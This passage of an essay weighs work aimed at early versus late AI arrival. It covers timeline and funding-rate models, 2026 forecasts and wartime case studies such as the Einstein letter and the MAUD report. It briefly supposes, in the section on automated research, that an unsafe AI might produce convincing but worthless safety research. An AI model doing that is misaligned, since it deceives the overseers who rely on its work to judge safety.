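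Cotton-Barratt chose assumptions for the two models that err in opposite directions, and thought the truth lay somewhere between. The growth model is more extreme because it requires growth to continue without levelling off until the deadline, and to come entirely from earlier work. If most new researchers join because AI has become impressive, and would have joined without any recruiting, the direct-value model is closer to the truth.

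### How far the answer depends on the estimates

The researchers disagreed widely. Eight of them estimated the ratio of probabilities after a discussion. The other quantities each had five estimates, made without a discussion.

| Ratio | Lowest estimate | Median | Highest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, early ÷ late | 0.17 | 0.22 | 1.7 |
| Relevance of today's work, early ÷ late | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
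| Total effort by the deadline, late ÷ early | 1.4 | 10 | 30 |
| Past work, late ÷ early | 1 | 3 | 10 |

Changing one estimate can reverse either result. Someone who accepts the other medians but expects the late problem to get only 1.4 times as much effort gets 0.22 × 1.5 × 1.4 = 0.46 from the direct-value model, and should prefer the late scenario by a factor of two. Someone who thinks the late scenario has had 6.5 times as much past work gets 0.22 × 6.5 = 1.4 from the growth model, and should prefer the early one. The direct-value model would give 0.12 for a person who held all the lowest estimates and 153 for a person who held all the highest. Cotton-Barratt did not publish who gave which answers, so it isn't clear whether anyone's views were that one-sided.

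The value of a unit of late work depends on 1/r, so uncertainty about the total effort should be handled by averaging 1/r, not r. Suppose the late problem is equally likely to attract twice as much effort as the early one or fifty times as much. The average is 26 times as much, but a unit of late work is worth, on average, the same as if the late problem were certain to attract slightly less than four times as much. The direct-value model then gives about 1.3 instead of 3.3. An even chance that later generations will neglect the problem therefore removes most of the case for concentrating on the early scenario.

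The result also depends heavily on the assumption that the chance of success rises with the logarithm of effort, as Cotton-Barratt warned. If it rose with the square root instead, ten times as much effort would divide the value of an additional unit by only about 3.2, and the direct-value model would give almost exactly 1.

He concluded that neither kind of work seemed better by several orders of magnitude, so a very good opportunity in one scenario should often beat an ordinary one in the other. He thought work for the late scenario was useful mainly if it attracted more work, and that people should design it to do so. He also thought the models weakly supported giving more attention to the early scenario.

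He also had a reason for that view that did not come from the models. A person who spends twenty years preparing for something with a 1 per cent chance of happening will very probably look foolish afterwards, and people hate looking foolish. They also like problems that are close and concrete, which has the opposite effect, but he suspected that the fear of embarrassment was stronger.

### How fast to spend a fund

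A donor with a large fund has a slightly different problem, because she can invest whatever she does not spend this year. Dickens (2021), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?*, found that under plausible assumptions the expected arrival date of AI directly affects how quickly she should spend on safety research. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, built a much more detailed model. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the full range of human abilities.)

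They imagine a single funder who controls all the money that the effective altruism movement has set aside for risks from AI, which they put at about $4 billion. Each year she spends some of it on research and some on influence over the people who develop AI, and the rest earns a return. With their default figures, the three stocks change as follows:

Money: M′ = rM − x_R − x_I

Research: R′ = x_R^0.3 − 0.03R

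Influence: I′ = c(t) × x_I^0.2 × I^0.3 − 0.25I

A prime marks a quantity's rate of change over time, r is the rate of return, and x_R and x_I are the amounts spent on research and on influence. The exponents 0.3 and 0.2 represent diminishing returns. Doubling a year's spending produces only 23 per cent more new research, or 15 per cent more new influence. This discourages the funder from spending everything at once.

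Research loses 3 per cent of its value a year as the technology changes. Influence halves in less than three years because the companies the funder influences may lose their lead, but having some influence makes it easier to gain more. The term c(t) falls over time because other people compete for the same influence, which Cook and Corlouer guessed would eventually cost fifty times as much as in 2015.

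Research and influence together make up the funder's preparedness, and the chance that AI turns out well is an S-shaped function of it. When preparedness is very low, a little more does almost nothing. In the middle of the curve each addition helps a lot, and near the top there is little left to gain. The funder then chooses the spending schedule with the highest score:

U = ∫ p(t) × Q(t) × e^(−0.02t) dt

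Here p(t) is the probability density of AI arriving at time t, and Q(t) is the chance of success if it arrives then. The last factor applies a discount of 2 per cent a year for other catastrophes and anything else that might make the work useless. Like the formula for counterfactual value, this one covers several scenarios, in this case the possible arrival dates.

Cook and Corlouer solved this numerically for three levels of difficulty and three forecasts. AI that arrived in 2022 would have had a 25 per cent chance of turning out well in the easy case, 10 per cent in the medium case and 4 per cent in the hard case. The table gives the best average share of the fund to spend each year from 2022 to 2030.

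| Difficulty | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | about 25% | about 18% | about 15% |
| Medium | about 30% | about 12% | about 10% |
| Hard | about 35% | about 8% | about 5 to 6.5% |

The highest and lowest spending rates both occur when the problem is hard. If the deadline is near, the funder should spend quickly, because money left over after it is worthless to her. If she has more time, she should save until she can afford to reach the steep part of the S-curve, because spending now would only move her along the flat bottom.

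According to Cook and Corlouer, actual spending on AI risk was at most 3 per cent of the available capital a year. They compared the best schedules with a steady 4 per cent and found gains of 1.6 to 39 per cent in the score. Their summary gives a gain of 15 to 50 per cent in most cases, but only three of the nine cases in their comparison reach 15 per cent. They do describe the figures in that comparison as lower bounds. The gain over a funder who spends exactly what her investments earn was generally 5 to 15 per cent. These are relative gains, so an improvement of 15 per cent would raise a 30 per cent chance of success to 34.5 per cent. The funder's score falls from 0.32 to 0.22 with half as much money and rises to 0.67 with ten times as much.

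The rates in the table are also for a funder who knows how hard the problem is and how quickly her returns diminish. In November 2022 Cook added a simulation in which nearly all the inputs were uncertain. In that simulation, the best fixed rate was only 4 to 6 per cent a year. If the rate could change once, the best plan was about 8 per cent until 2030 and 6 per cent afterwards. These rates are much closer to existing practice than the headline figure of 35 per cent, though Cook warned that the simulation used few samples.

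Cook and Corlouer also tried a model that is closer to Ord's distinction between building capacity and working directly on a risk. The funder has a stock of skills, people and trust that grows by itself, and she can draw on it for direct work, which loses half its value in about 17 months. In this model, she should use up to about 3 per cent of her capacity a year if she expects AI around 2040 or 2050, and 5 to 10 per cent if she expects it around 2030. These rates are much lower, partly because direct work goes out of date so quickly. Whether a donor should hurry therefore depends on whether what she pays for will still be useful when AI arrives.

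### A warning shortly before the deadline

In some versions of the model, the funder gets a late warning, after which she knows exactly when AI will arrive and can make a last effort. A six-month warning in which she can spend a tenth of her money raises her score by 36 per cent compared with no warning. A one-year warning in which she can spend a fifth raises it by 56 per cent.

Cook and Corlouer found that the funder should save less if she knows that a warning will come. A possible reason is that they assumed money would buy very little research in the final months, when the most useful work might take place inside a few secure laboratories. Doubling the spending on research would speed it up by less than 4 per cent. But they also assumed that people who had already done a lot of research could make better use of the time, so that doubling the earlier stock of research would raise the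 rate of new work by 23 per cent. If these assumptions are right, the funder can prepare for a warning better by having competent people in place than by saving money.

They did not include false alarms, except by assuming that doubt about the warning would hold back some of the spending. A funder who spends all her money after a false alarm would have none left when a real warning came. Their results therefore show the value of a reliable warning, which no one can count on getting.

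Cook and Corlouer acknowledge that their model is rough. Cook had thought about each of its around 40 inputs for at least five minutes, but "sometimes no more". The numerical method does not always find the best schedule. The funder cannot delay the arrival of AI, AI cannot help with safety research, and safety research cannot speed up AI, at least in the default version.

They considered the model's treatment of outside research its biggest weakness, especially for anyone who expects AI to take a long time. The model does not explicitly include work the funder does not pay for, such as academic research. This omission hardly matters if outsiders do very little, but the funder's own schedule hardly matters if they do a great deal.

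The model assumed that the fund would grow by 20 per cent a year at first, slowing towards 8.5 per cent, but this proved wrong almost at once. More than half of the movement's estimated wealth, $17 billion, belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which went bankrupt within three weeks of the model's publication. Cook's simulation that November allowed for negative returns, but neither version fully captures how strong a reason donors have to spend early when their fortune depends on one company.

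### The same inputs in 2026

The forecasts have changed a great deal since these models appeared. Ord cites a graph from Metaculus, a prediction site, in which the average forecast of the time until AGI fell from about 50 years to about 5 within five years. But individual forecasters remain very uncertain. Kokotajlo, who has a reputation for expecting AI early, thinks 2028 is the most likely year for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His median is 2030, and he gives a 10 per cent chance that it will take more than 25 years. One reader of Ord pointed out that Kokotajlo's 10th and 90th percentiles for superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, are 168 years apart. In an interview with Robert Wiblin in August 2026, Ord kept to his median of 2038 for transformative AI but could not rule out its arrival within nine months.

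A curve drawn through Ord's published figures puts very roughly 40 per cent of the probability before 2035, the end of Cotton-Barratt's early scenario, and about the same between 2035 and 2085. Transformative AI is not quite the same as human-level AI, but the ratio of probabilities now seems closer to 1 than to 0.22. If nothing else had changed, the direct-value model would give 15 and the growth model 3, and both would favour the early scenario.

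However, more people now work on the scenario in which AI arrives early. Ord believes that professionals in the field already hedge strongly against this scenario, and may even be betting on it, though he admits that nobody can see all of their work. He finds many more calls for work aimed at very short timelines than at long ones. In the growth model, if the two scenarios are equally likely, extra work is worth more on whichever has received less so far, and that may now be the late one. The embarrassment that Cotton-Barratt worried about seems to have put off fewer people than he expected.

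The field as a whole has also grown quickly. By a rough count, organizations that work on AI safety had the equivalent of about 400 full-time staff in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025, not counting much of the work in universities. Cotton-Barratt's colleagues guessed that the late problem would get ten times as much effort as the early one. If the deadlines were 25 years apart, growth of 10 per cent a year would produce about that ratio, and growth of 20 per cent a ratio of about 95. So the direct-value model still gives a strong reason to work on early AI, unless the growth stops. But if the newcomers came because earlier researchers had recruited and trained them, their arrival supports the growth model instead, and the staff numbers do not show why they came.

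A reader who replied to Ord argued that most people should still focus on short timelines. Plans for the next few years can be more specific because less will have changed. The reader also thought that worlds where AI arrives early are more dangerous and so offer more chances to help. Work aimed at those worlds tends to remain useful if AI takes longer, while work aimed at the distant future is less useful if AI comes soon.

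The claim about usefulness affects Cotton-Barratt's result because he treated work on the two scenarios as independent, which he knew was unrealistic. Suppose a unit of late-scenario work is worth 1 in its own scenario and a unit of early-scenario work is worth 0.66 in its own, as in the growth model. Suppose also that early-scenario work is half as useful in the late scenario as work meant for that scenario, and that late-scenario work is a tenth as useful in the early scenario as work meant for that one. The totals are then 0.66 + 0.5 = 1.16 for early-scenario work and 1 + 0.066 = 1.07 for late-scenario work. Early-scenario work now ranks first, though the difference is far too small to rely on.

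Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) focuses on how much good a given effort would do in each scenario, leaving aside how likely each one is. The forum version, *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, argues that the usual case for short timelines being higher leverage omits some major advantages of longer ones, and that too few people consider the expected value of the future itself. Cotton-Barratt's formula has no term for that value. If averting a catastrophe in 2050 would lead to a future twice as good as averting one in 2028 would, his ratio should be halved.

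Both models also treat the arrival of AI as the deadline. Multiplier argues that forecasters should ask when people will make the most important decisions, which need not be when AI reaches some level of ability. Szilard's petition, for example, came before the bombing of Hiroshima but too late to prevent it. If governments and companies settle the main questions about AI several years before it transforms the world, anyone who wants to influence them has less time than the forecasts suggest.

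Another reader disagreed with Ord that the field has hedged well. This reader thought people were doing too much research on making AI safe and too little to slow its arrival. The reader also knew of almost no research on the other problems AI might cause that considered how people would solve them if time were short. Neither model can assess the proposal to slow AI down, because in both, nothing people do changes the arrival date.

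The forecasts span most of Cook and Corlouer's table. Kokotajlo's median matches the 2030 column, and Ord's is close to the 2040 column. At medium difficulty, the recommended spending rates in those columns are 30 per cent and 12 per cent of the fund a year. These rates are for a funder who started in 2022. One who starts in 2026 and expects AI in 2030 has half as long to spend the money, so she would presumably have to spend it faster.

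### When AI does the later work

AI systems now do some AI safety research, and they will probably do more as they improve. Later labour may therefore be much cheaper than people assumed in 2015, which would strengthen the case for waiting.

Cotton-Barratt's formula gives a rough idea of how much work by AI systems would change the comparison. His colleagues set total effort at 1 for the early scenario and 10 for the late one. If AI systems add 20 units in the last year or two before the deadline in either scenario, the totals become 21 and 30, so the late problem gets only 1.4 times as much work as the early one. With the other estimates from 2015, the direct-value result falls from 3.3 to about 0.5. With equal probabilities, it falls from 15 to about 2. A unit of human work also loses value in both scenarios, by about 95 per cent in the early one and two-thirds in the late one.

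This assumes that automated work can replace human work and that people can judge its quality. An unsafe AI might produce convincing but worthless safety research. If people need a way to check the results before they can trust them, early work on finding one becomes more valuable as the amount of automated research grows. In Ord's terms, such work is a kind of course setting.

Cook and Corlouer suggested that users who expect help from AI could represent it as a late warning with high returns to research. They guessed that money would buy very little research at that stage. If a funder could instead pay for thousands of automated researchers in the final months, she would have a good reason to hold back more of her fund. She would also need to be sure that the companies would let her use their best systems and that there would be time to act on the findings.

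### What the years since 2014 can show

More than a decade has passed since Ord gave his advice, so it is possible to check some of his reasoning against events.

Nearsightedness was a real problem. Ord, writing in 2026, notes that large language models and transformers, the network design behind them, did not exist nine years earlier. Anyone who designed safeguards for a particular kind of AI in 2014 probably chose the wrong kind. More general questions stayed relevant longer. Cotton-Barratt's example of direct research, how to give an AI the right values, is still a central problem for today's systems.

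Some slow projects have also succeeded. Ord recalls that when he met Allan Dafoe ten years ago, he didn't know what Dafoe meant by "AI governance", the field Dafoe was trying to found. It now has hundreds of practitioners, and many governments want their help. Ord also hesitated to write *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, because he feared that AGI was too close for it to matter. There was time, and he regularly meets people who work on the largest risks because they read it. He later decided against writing another book because of the same fear, which he now believes he gave too much weight.

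These cases show that AI did not arrive too soon for this kind of work to have an effect, but not that the work was the best use of the time. All this work was also meant to make the arrival of transformative AI go well, and transformative AI has not arrived yet. If it comes in 2028, ten years of movement building may look too slow, while much of today's urgent research may look premature if it comes in 2060.

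The 2026 discussion of the Global Priorities Project essay shows how much people's judgement of the past depends on their forecasts. One reader wished for more investment in growth, on the model of the School for Moral Ambition, which encourages people to choose careers that do good. Another said they answered the forum's question about the past decade largely on the belief that people who expect AI soon had too much influence on the debate. Someone who expects AI sooner could reach the opposite conclusion about the same ten years.

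Even the arrival of AI will only partly show which forecasts were good. The median estimate of Cotton-Barratt's colleagues implies a chance of about 18 per cent for the early scenario, if AI arrives within the 70 years he considered. If AI does arrive before 2035, that will be strong evidence against a forecast of 1 per cent, because the colleagues' estimate made the event eighteen times as likely. But it will do little to show whether 18 or 40 per cent was the better estimate. A single outcome is even weaker evidence of whether people divided their work well between the two scenarios.

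It is also hard to know how much of today's field exists because of the early work. AI companies might have hired safety researchers anyway once customers noticed faults in their products, and governments that now consult specialists in AI governance would have looked for advice somewhere. How much time Dafoe and the people who joined him gained depends on how much later others would have built the same field, which could be a year or a decade.

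## Whether the outcome would have come anyway

If others would have founded the same field a year later, its founder brought it forward by a year. That year may be worth a great deal or nothing, depending on what happens in it. The same is true of delaying a dangerous technology by a year, or warning a government a year before anyone else would have.

### Spare causes and stand-ins

An outcome is overdetermined if it has several sufficient causes, so that removing one does not prevent it. Suppose lightning and an arsonist each start a fire big enough to burn down the same barn. The barn would have burned even if the police had caught the arsonist before he got there. A person is replaceable if somebody else would have done the same thing in their absence. Suppose there is no lightning, but the arsonist has a partner who will start the fire if he doesn't. Only one of them starts a fire, but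 stopping the arsonist alone would still not save the barn.

One person's counterfactual value is small whether that person is replaceable or the outcome is overdetermined, but the two do not always occur together. If any of three surgeons on duty could save a patient who will die without an operation, each surgeon is replaceable, but the patient's survival is not overdetermined, because one of them must operate. Szilard's campaign for secrecy may be the opposite case. Perhaps no other physicist in 1939 would have organized it. But if lack of money and lack of skilled people were each enough to stop Germany from building a bomb, Germany's failure was overdetermined and the campaign changed little.

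Someone who is replaceable can leave the job to her substitute and look for work that nobody else will do, though she should first check that the substitute is as good and as quick. If a person's goal is overdetermined, she has to ask how far she can rely on the other causes to bring it about.

Someone deciding whether to act can seldom be sure beforehand that other causes would prevent the outcome. If a hostile state's weapon programme has an 80 per cent chance of failing for lack of money and, independently, a 50 per cent chance of failing for lack of materials, its chance of success is 10 per cent. A secrecy campaign that would stop three in ten of the programmes that would otherwise succeed lowers this to 7 per cent. Against a state with plenty of money and materials, the same campaign would have lowered the chance from 100 per cent to 70. The other causes therefore reduce the campaign's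 value by nine-tenths.

People can also use this reasoning to justify skipping necessary work. If two inspectors check the same valve, each can truthfully say that the other would catch a fault, but the plant is in danger if both skip the check.

### What simultaneous discovery shows

The usual evidence that a discovery would have come anyway is that somebody else made it at about the same time. In a 1922 paper on whether inventions are inevitable, William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1961 that this is the normal pattern in science. He thought many apparent exceptions arose because one person's publication had stopped others from finishing the same work.

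Nuclear fission seems to be a discovery that would have come soon anyway. In *A bomb without Einstein?*, Wellerstein (2014) writes that if Hahn, Meitner and Strassmann had not found it when they did, someone else probably would have soon afterward, since teams in Paris and at Berkeley were doing similar experiments. In a comment below the post, he quotes Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory. Lawrence wrote just after the war that his colleague Philip Abelson had been about to discover fission, and that the Americans would have had it within a few weeks if the Germans had kept it secret. Lawrence was arguing against secrecy in basic science, so he had a motive to make the delay sound short, but his estimate is plausible.

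However, the date of the discovery was much less fixed than this suggests. Fermi's team had split uranium in 1934, but for more than four years nobody understood what had happened. Wellerstein told Grace that physicists expected a nucleus to gain or lose a proton or a neutron, and that it took a very large conceptual leap to imagine one breaking apart completely. If somebody had made that leap in 1935, every government would have had several more years to think about bombs before the war. A list of simultaneous discoveries cannot reveal such delays, because it includes only discoveries that people made and doesn't show how much earlier each could have been made.

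The evidence suggests that someone else would have made the same discovery fairly soon, but not that it would have happened at the same time or in the same country. This hardly matters for a theorem, but with a weapon, delaying it by a year or changing which country develops it may be the main reason to act.

### What a delay is worth

Delaying a technology prevents something only if the technology is then completed after a date that matters. Suppose a country is at war with a rival that is trying to build a decisive weapon. The rival will finish the weapon within the next ten years, and the war will end within the next four. Each event is equally likely to happen at any moment in its period, and the two dates are independent.

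The war lasts two years on average, and the rival has a 10 per cent chance of finishing in any given year, so there is a 20 per cent chance that the weapon is ready in time. Now suppose someone delays the rival's work by a year. The weapon can then matter only if the war lasts more than a year, which has a probability of three-quarters. In that case the war continues for another year and a half on average. The chance that the weapon is ready in time is 0.75 × 1.5 × 10 per cent, or 11.25 per cent. For a delay of d years, up to four, the general formula is

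P(ready in time) = (4 − d)² / 80

| Delay | Chance that the weapon is ready before the war ends |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| 1 month | 19.2% |
| 6 months | 15.3% |
| 1 year | 11.25% |
| 2 years | 5% |
| 3 years | 1.25% |
| 4 years | 0% |

The first year of delay makes a difference of 8.75 percentage points and the fourth only 1.25, because the war has usually ended by then. A one-month delay, roughly what Lawrence thought the Germans could have gained by hiding fission, makes a difference of less than one point. If a million lives were at stake, that would still be about 8,000 lives in expectation.

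These values are ex ante. If the rival turns out to have been six years away from a weapon, the year's delay had no value ex post, and neither did any other delay in the table. This may well be true of the German programme, which was far behind. But if the rival would have finished a month before the war ended, even a five-week delay would have prevented it from having the weapon in time. Someone who has to act during the war doesn't know when the rival will finish or when the war will end, and 8.75 points is the best estimate she can make.

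### Postponing a danger or avoiding it

In this example, the danger ends with the war. Other dangers have no end date, and a delay may only postpone a catastrophe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom holds that unless scientific and technological work effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important capability that technology could possibly give them. He also compares invention to drawing balls from an urn that may contain a black one, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. If there is one and people keep drawing forever, they will find it however slowly they draw.

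Bostrom's claim does not include a timeline. Someone can accept that many countries would eventually have learned to build nuclear weapons and still care very much whether Germany had them in 1944. The claim also assumes that technological development continues, which an effective agreement to stop might prevent.

A more surprising objection to delay is that it can increase the total risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, begin with dangers that come from having a technology, such as a standoff between nuclear powers, which they call state risk. Each level of technology A has a hazard rate δ(A), the chance of catastrophe per year. If Ȧ is the speed of progress, 1/Ȧ is the time people spend at each level, and the cumulative risk X and the chance of survival S are

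X = ∫ δ(A) × (1/Ȧ) dA  and  S = e^(−X)

Suppose humanity has to pass through a dangerous period before technology makes it safe. At the present speed of technological progress, the period lasts a century, with a 0.5 per cent risk of catastrophe each year. Humanity's chance of getting through is about 61 per cent. At twice the speed, the period lasts fifty years and the chance rises to about 78 per cent. If progress stopped halfway, the annual risk would stay at 0.5 per cent and a catastrophe would be certain eventually. If advanced technology never becomes safe, a catastrophe is certain at any speed, so faster progress does not make it more likely.

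Trammell and Aschenbrenner use a model to explain why technology might become safe. In the model, every advance makes the world more dangerous, but a planner can reduce the hazard by giving up some consumption. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and their future is worth more, so the planner gives up more consumption for safety. The hazard first rises and then falls. It falls fast enough to give humanity a chance of permanent survival only if the coefficient of relative risk aversion is above one. In a simulation with a hazard of about 0.1 per cent a year today, the chance of survival is about 65 per cent, and a sudden ten-year leap in technology raises it by about 0.7 percentage points.

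The argument applies only if all technologies speed up together and governments respond to danger roughly as they should. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a case in which faster progress is fatal. Suppose safety measures improve on a fixed schedule, so that the hazard after t years is the technology level divided by (1 + t)². If technology grows as (1 + t)^0.5, the cumulative risk is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14 per cent. If it grows as (1 + t)^1.5, the cumulative risk has no limit and the chance of survival is zero. Similarly, in the wartime example, the war will end whether or not the weapon is ready, so slowing the weapon allows more time for the war to end first. A result about progress in general is therefore not an argument against slowing one weapon in one country during one war.

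Risk can also come from developing a technology, as in Bostrom's urn. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that the effect of speed then depends on how the yearly hazard responds to it. If doubling the speed of progress doubles the yearly hazard, the total risk stays the same, because the period is half as long. If haste makes people careless and the yearly hazard rises by a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8, the total risk rises by about 41 per cent. If the yearly hazard rises by a factor of only 2^0.5, or about 1.4, the total risk falls by about 29 per cent. Good policy makes it more likely, but not certain, that speed reduces the risk.

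A planner who can influence individual technologies can choose a different speed for each. In 2022 Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues developed the idea of differential technology development, delaying technologies that increase risk and bringing forward those that reduce it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may do more against pandemics than changing the pace of all research. This approach also answers Bostrom's claim, because even if people eventually get both the pathogen and the vaccine, it matters a great deal which they get first.

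It is difficult to know which technologies belong in which group. A better method of growing viruses can help people who make vaccines and people who make weapons, and the nearsightedness that Ord described makes it hard to predict years ahead which use will dominate. Sometimes there is also no good defence to bring forward. Frisch and Peierls (1940), in *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, told the British government that no shelter against an atomic bomb was both effective and usable on a large scale. The only protection they could propose was to train squads to measure radioactivity and keep people out of the contaminated area. They thought the best answer to a German bomb was the threat of a British one, which meant developing the same technology that created the risk.

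### The letter to Roosevelt

Einstein's letter of August 1939 is a useful test of these ideas because popular histories attribute such a large effect to it. The Nuclear Museum's *The Einstein-Szilard Letter* (2017) says it "changed the course of history" and led to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Virtual Tour* also traces the project to the letter.

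Szilard first planned to warn Belgium not to sell Germany uranium from the Congo, and he approached Einstein because Einstein knew the Belgian queen. Then he met Alexander Sachs, an economist who could get an appointment with Roosevelt, and decided to write to the President instead. The letter described a bomb, carried by boat, that could destroy a whole port. Sachs did not see Roosevelt until 11 October, six weeks into the war. According to *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), an official history from the US Department of Energy, Roosevelt was noncommittal and worried about the money, but Sachs persuaded him over breakfast the next day.

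Ruzza's *Dawn of a Thousand Sun* finds no weak link in this seemingly fragile chain of events. Einstein and Szilard had also tried to recruit the aviator Charles Lindbergh as a courier, until he gave a speech in September in favour of keeping America out of the war. Szilard had been pressing Sachs, and was ready to look for somebody else if Sachs failed. Without Einstein, Szilard might have found another famous physicist to sign, perhaps Fermi. Einstein and Sachs therefore seem to have been replaceable, but Szilard does not, since all these alternatives depended on his efforts to find them.

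But even if such a letter was bound to reach Roosevelt, it may not have led to the bomb. Wellerstein points out that Roosevelt had already heard about fission. Earlier in 1939, Fermi had told Navy officials that uranium might serve as an explosive. He sounded doubtful, but Ruzza reports that the talk led to some funding. Roosevelt had told Sachs what the Navy thought.

After the letter, the government formed the Advisory Committee on Uranium, a small group under Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards. It first met on 21 October 1939, and in February 1940 the government spent $6,000 at its recommendation. After September 1942 the government spent about 300,000 times as much on the bomb. The committee was meant to find out whether reactors or bombs were feasible in time for the war, and it had no plan to build either. Wellerstein suspects that without it a similar committee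 would have appeared elsewhere in the government, perhaps at the Naval Research Laboratory.

He thinks it would certainly have appeared by the summer of 1940. That June, the science administrator Vannevar Bush persuaded Roosevelt to set up the National Defense Research Committee, which took over the uranium work. Gosling records that Bush got the President's approval in less than ten minutes.

### The report that started a bomb programme

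By the middle of 1941, the American work had not convinced the people in charge that a bomb was worth the effort. Bush asked the National Academy of Sciences for a review. Its report of 17 May forecast radioactive material that aircraft could drop on an enemy by 1943, a reactor for ships in three or four years, and a bomb at an unknown date, no earlier than 1945. It discussed bombs only in connection with slow neutrons, which could not produce an effective explosion. A second review in July identified no immediate uses.

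More than a year earlier, two refugee physicists in Britain, Frisch and Peierls, had got much further. In their memorandum of March 1940, they calculated that about a pound of separated uranium-235 would be enough for a bomb as powerful as 1,000 tons of dynamite. They could not give a reliable cost, but thought it was not prohibitive. They warned that German scientists might have had the same idea, since all the theoretical data was in print, but wanted the government to keep the report secret in case none had. They wanted production to start at once, because it would be too late to begin once Germany was known to have a bomb.

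The estimate that made a uranium bomb seem practical was far too low. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, Frisch and Peierls put the critical mass at about 600 grams, while the modern value is about 46 kilograms, more than seventy times as much. They had overestimated how readily neutrons cause fission. But they said that the critical size was the one uncertain part of their argument, and that a small sample of separated uranium would be enough to resolve it.

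The memorandum helped bring about a British committee code-named MAUD. The Bodleian Libraries' *The Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, 1940, 1978-1995*, a catalogue entry for Peierls's papers, notes that all the histories of the period acknowledge the memorandum's role. In July 1941, the MAUD report estimated a critical mass of ten kilograms, gave specific plans for making a bomb, and concluded that one small enough for existing aircraft could be ready in about two years.

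The report was slow to reach the American scientists who needed it. *Vannevar Bush and Ernest Lawrence*, a history from the Y-12 nuclear plant at Oak Ridge, reports that Briggs received it but did not show it to his committee, as the British physicist Mark Oliphant discovered when he came to the United States in August. Oliphant then began persuading leading American scientists himself. According to Wellerstein, he convinced Bush, who took fission research away from the original committee in something of a coup. Oliphant matters less in Gosling's account, because Bush and his deputy, James Conant, had already received a draft through their London office in July. If Gosling is right, the report's findings reached Bush by two routes, and Oliphant was partly replaceable as well.

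On 9 October 1941, before receiving the new review he had ordered to check the British figures, Bush described them to Roosevelt. Roosevelt told him to find out as quickly as possible whether a bomb could be built and what it would cost, but not to start production. The review, which arrived on 6 November, put the critical mass between 2 and 100 kilograms and the cost of separating the uranium at $50 to $100 million. Bush appointed Lawrence, Arthur Compton and Harold Urey to run the main lines of research, and moved the big decisions to a small group that included the Vice President and the Secretary of War. When he pushed for full production late in 1942, he expected to spend $400 million and have bombs around the beginning of 1945. Wellerstein told Grace that the actual cost was five times as high, but that the estimated date was off by only about six months.

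Wellerstein concludes that the push for the Manhattan Project came from Britain, and that without that push the United States would probably not have had a bomb by the summer of 1945. MIRI also finds that the committee does not appear to have caused the later acceleration. Gosling calls Roosevelt's decision of October 1939 the first of many that led to the bomb. This is compatible with Wellerstein's view, because the decision could have come first without being necessary.

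The same test applies to the British MAUD report as to the letter. Lawrence had been campaigning for faster work since early 1941, and his laboratory had just shown that plutonium would split even more readily than uranium-235. In December the attack on Pearl Harbor brought the United States into the war, which would have made money easier to get in any case. An American programme might therefore have started without the report, perhaps in 1942 or 1943. But American physicists had the same published data as Frisch and Peierls, and fourteen months after the memorandum their official review still did not discuss a bomb that used fast neutrons. This is good evidence that Frisch and Peierls would have been hard to replace quickly.

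### The best case for the letter

Wellerstein told Grace that his interpretation is stronger than most historians', though he did not expect serious historians of physics to find it very controversial. There are several reasons to give the letter more weight than he does.

The $6,000 supported Fermi and Szilard's experiments with graphite and uranium at Columbia University. A Nuclear Museum profile of Szilard links Roosevelt's support, through Szilard's search for suitable graphite and uranium, to the first reactor in December 1942. That reactor opened the way to producing the plutonium used in the Trinity and Nagasaki bombs. The MAUD report had dismissed plutonium and recommended separating uranium-235 by gaseous diffusion, so the Americans were building on their own early work when they pursued a plutonium bomb. Wellerstein also concedes that the committee may have kept some scientists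 working on uranium who would otherwise have moved to other war work.

How much time the letter saved depends on what would have happened without it. If Bush's organization would have begun to pay for the same experiments in June 1940 anyway, the letter saved at most about eight months. It probably saved less, because private foundations paid for most of the work on reactors and uranium separation in 1939 and 1940, according to Gosling. Starting eight months earlier would have produced the bomb eight months earlier only if all later work had to wait for the reactor.

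The committee may even have slowed the programme. Its existence gave officials reason to think somebody was dealing with uranium, and Briggs kept the MAUD report from his colleagues. Without a committee, the British might have sent their findings straight to someone more energetic.

In the wartime example, a small change in timing could still have mattered a great deal. Germany surrendered ten weeks before the Trinity test, and Japan a month after it. If the letter brought the bomb forward by three months, the war with Japan might have ended before the bomb was ready had the letter not been sent. If something had brought the bomb forward by another three months, the United States would have had it while Germany was still fighting. To rule out such effects, Wellerstein's claim that the letter hardly affected the date would have to be accurate to within a few weeks, and nobody can reconstruct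 a hypothetical history that precisely. Wellerstein himself warns that history is chaotic, and that one cannot change a single variable and know the result.

### What an early warning to a government can do

Roosevelt agreed to act within a day of his first meeting with Sachs about Einstein's letter, but two years later there was still no bomb programme. Getting a government's attention was much easier than getting it to commit serious money. The letter said that a bomb was conceivable. The memorandum and the MAUD report gave a size, a method and eventually a date, all of which other scientists could check. Someone with a warning may therefore do better to spend some months on such a calculation before trying to reach the president.

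The comparison is somewhat unfair to the letter, because the British figures reached Bush after France had fallen, when he had direct access to the President and badly wanted evidence that uranium would be useful in the war. The same report might have achieved much less in 1939. Wellerstein thinks Bush was probably the most important person in getting the Manhattan Project started, because only he had the power and the will to turn a small research effort into a programme to build bombs. Even a good warning needs a recipient with that power and will, and the person who gives the warning can do little to create one.

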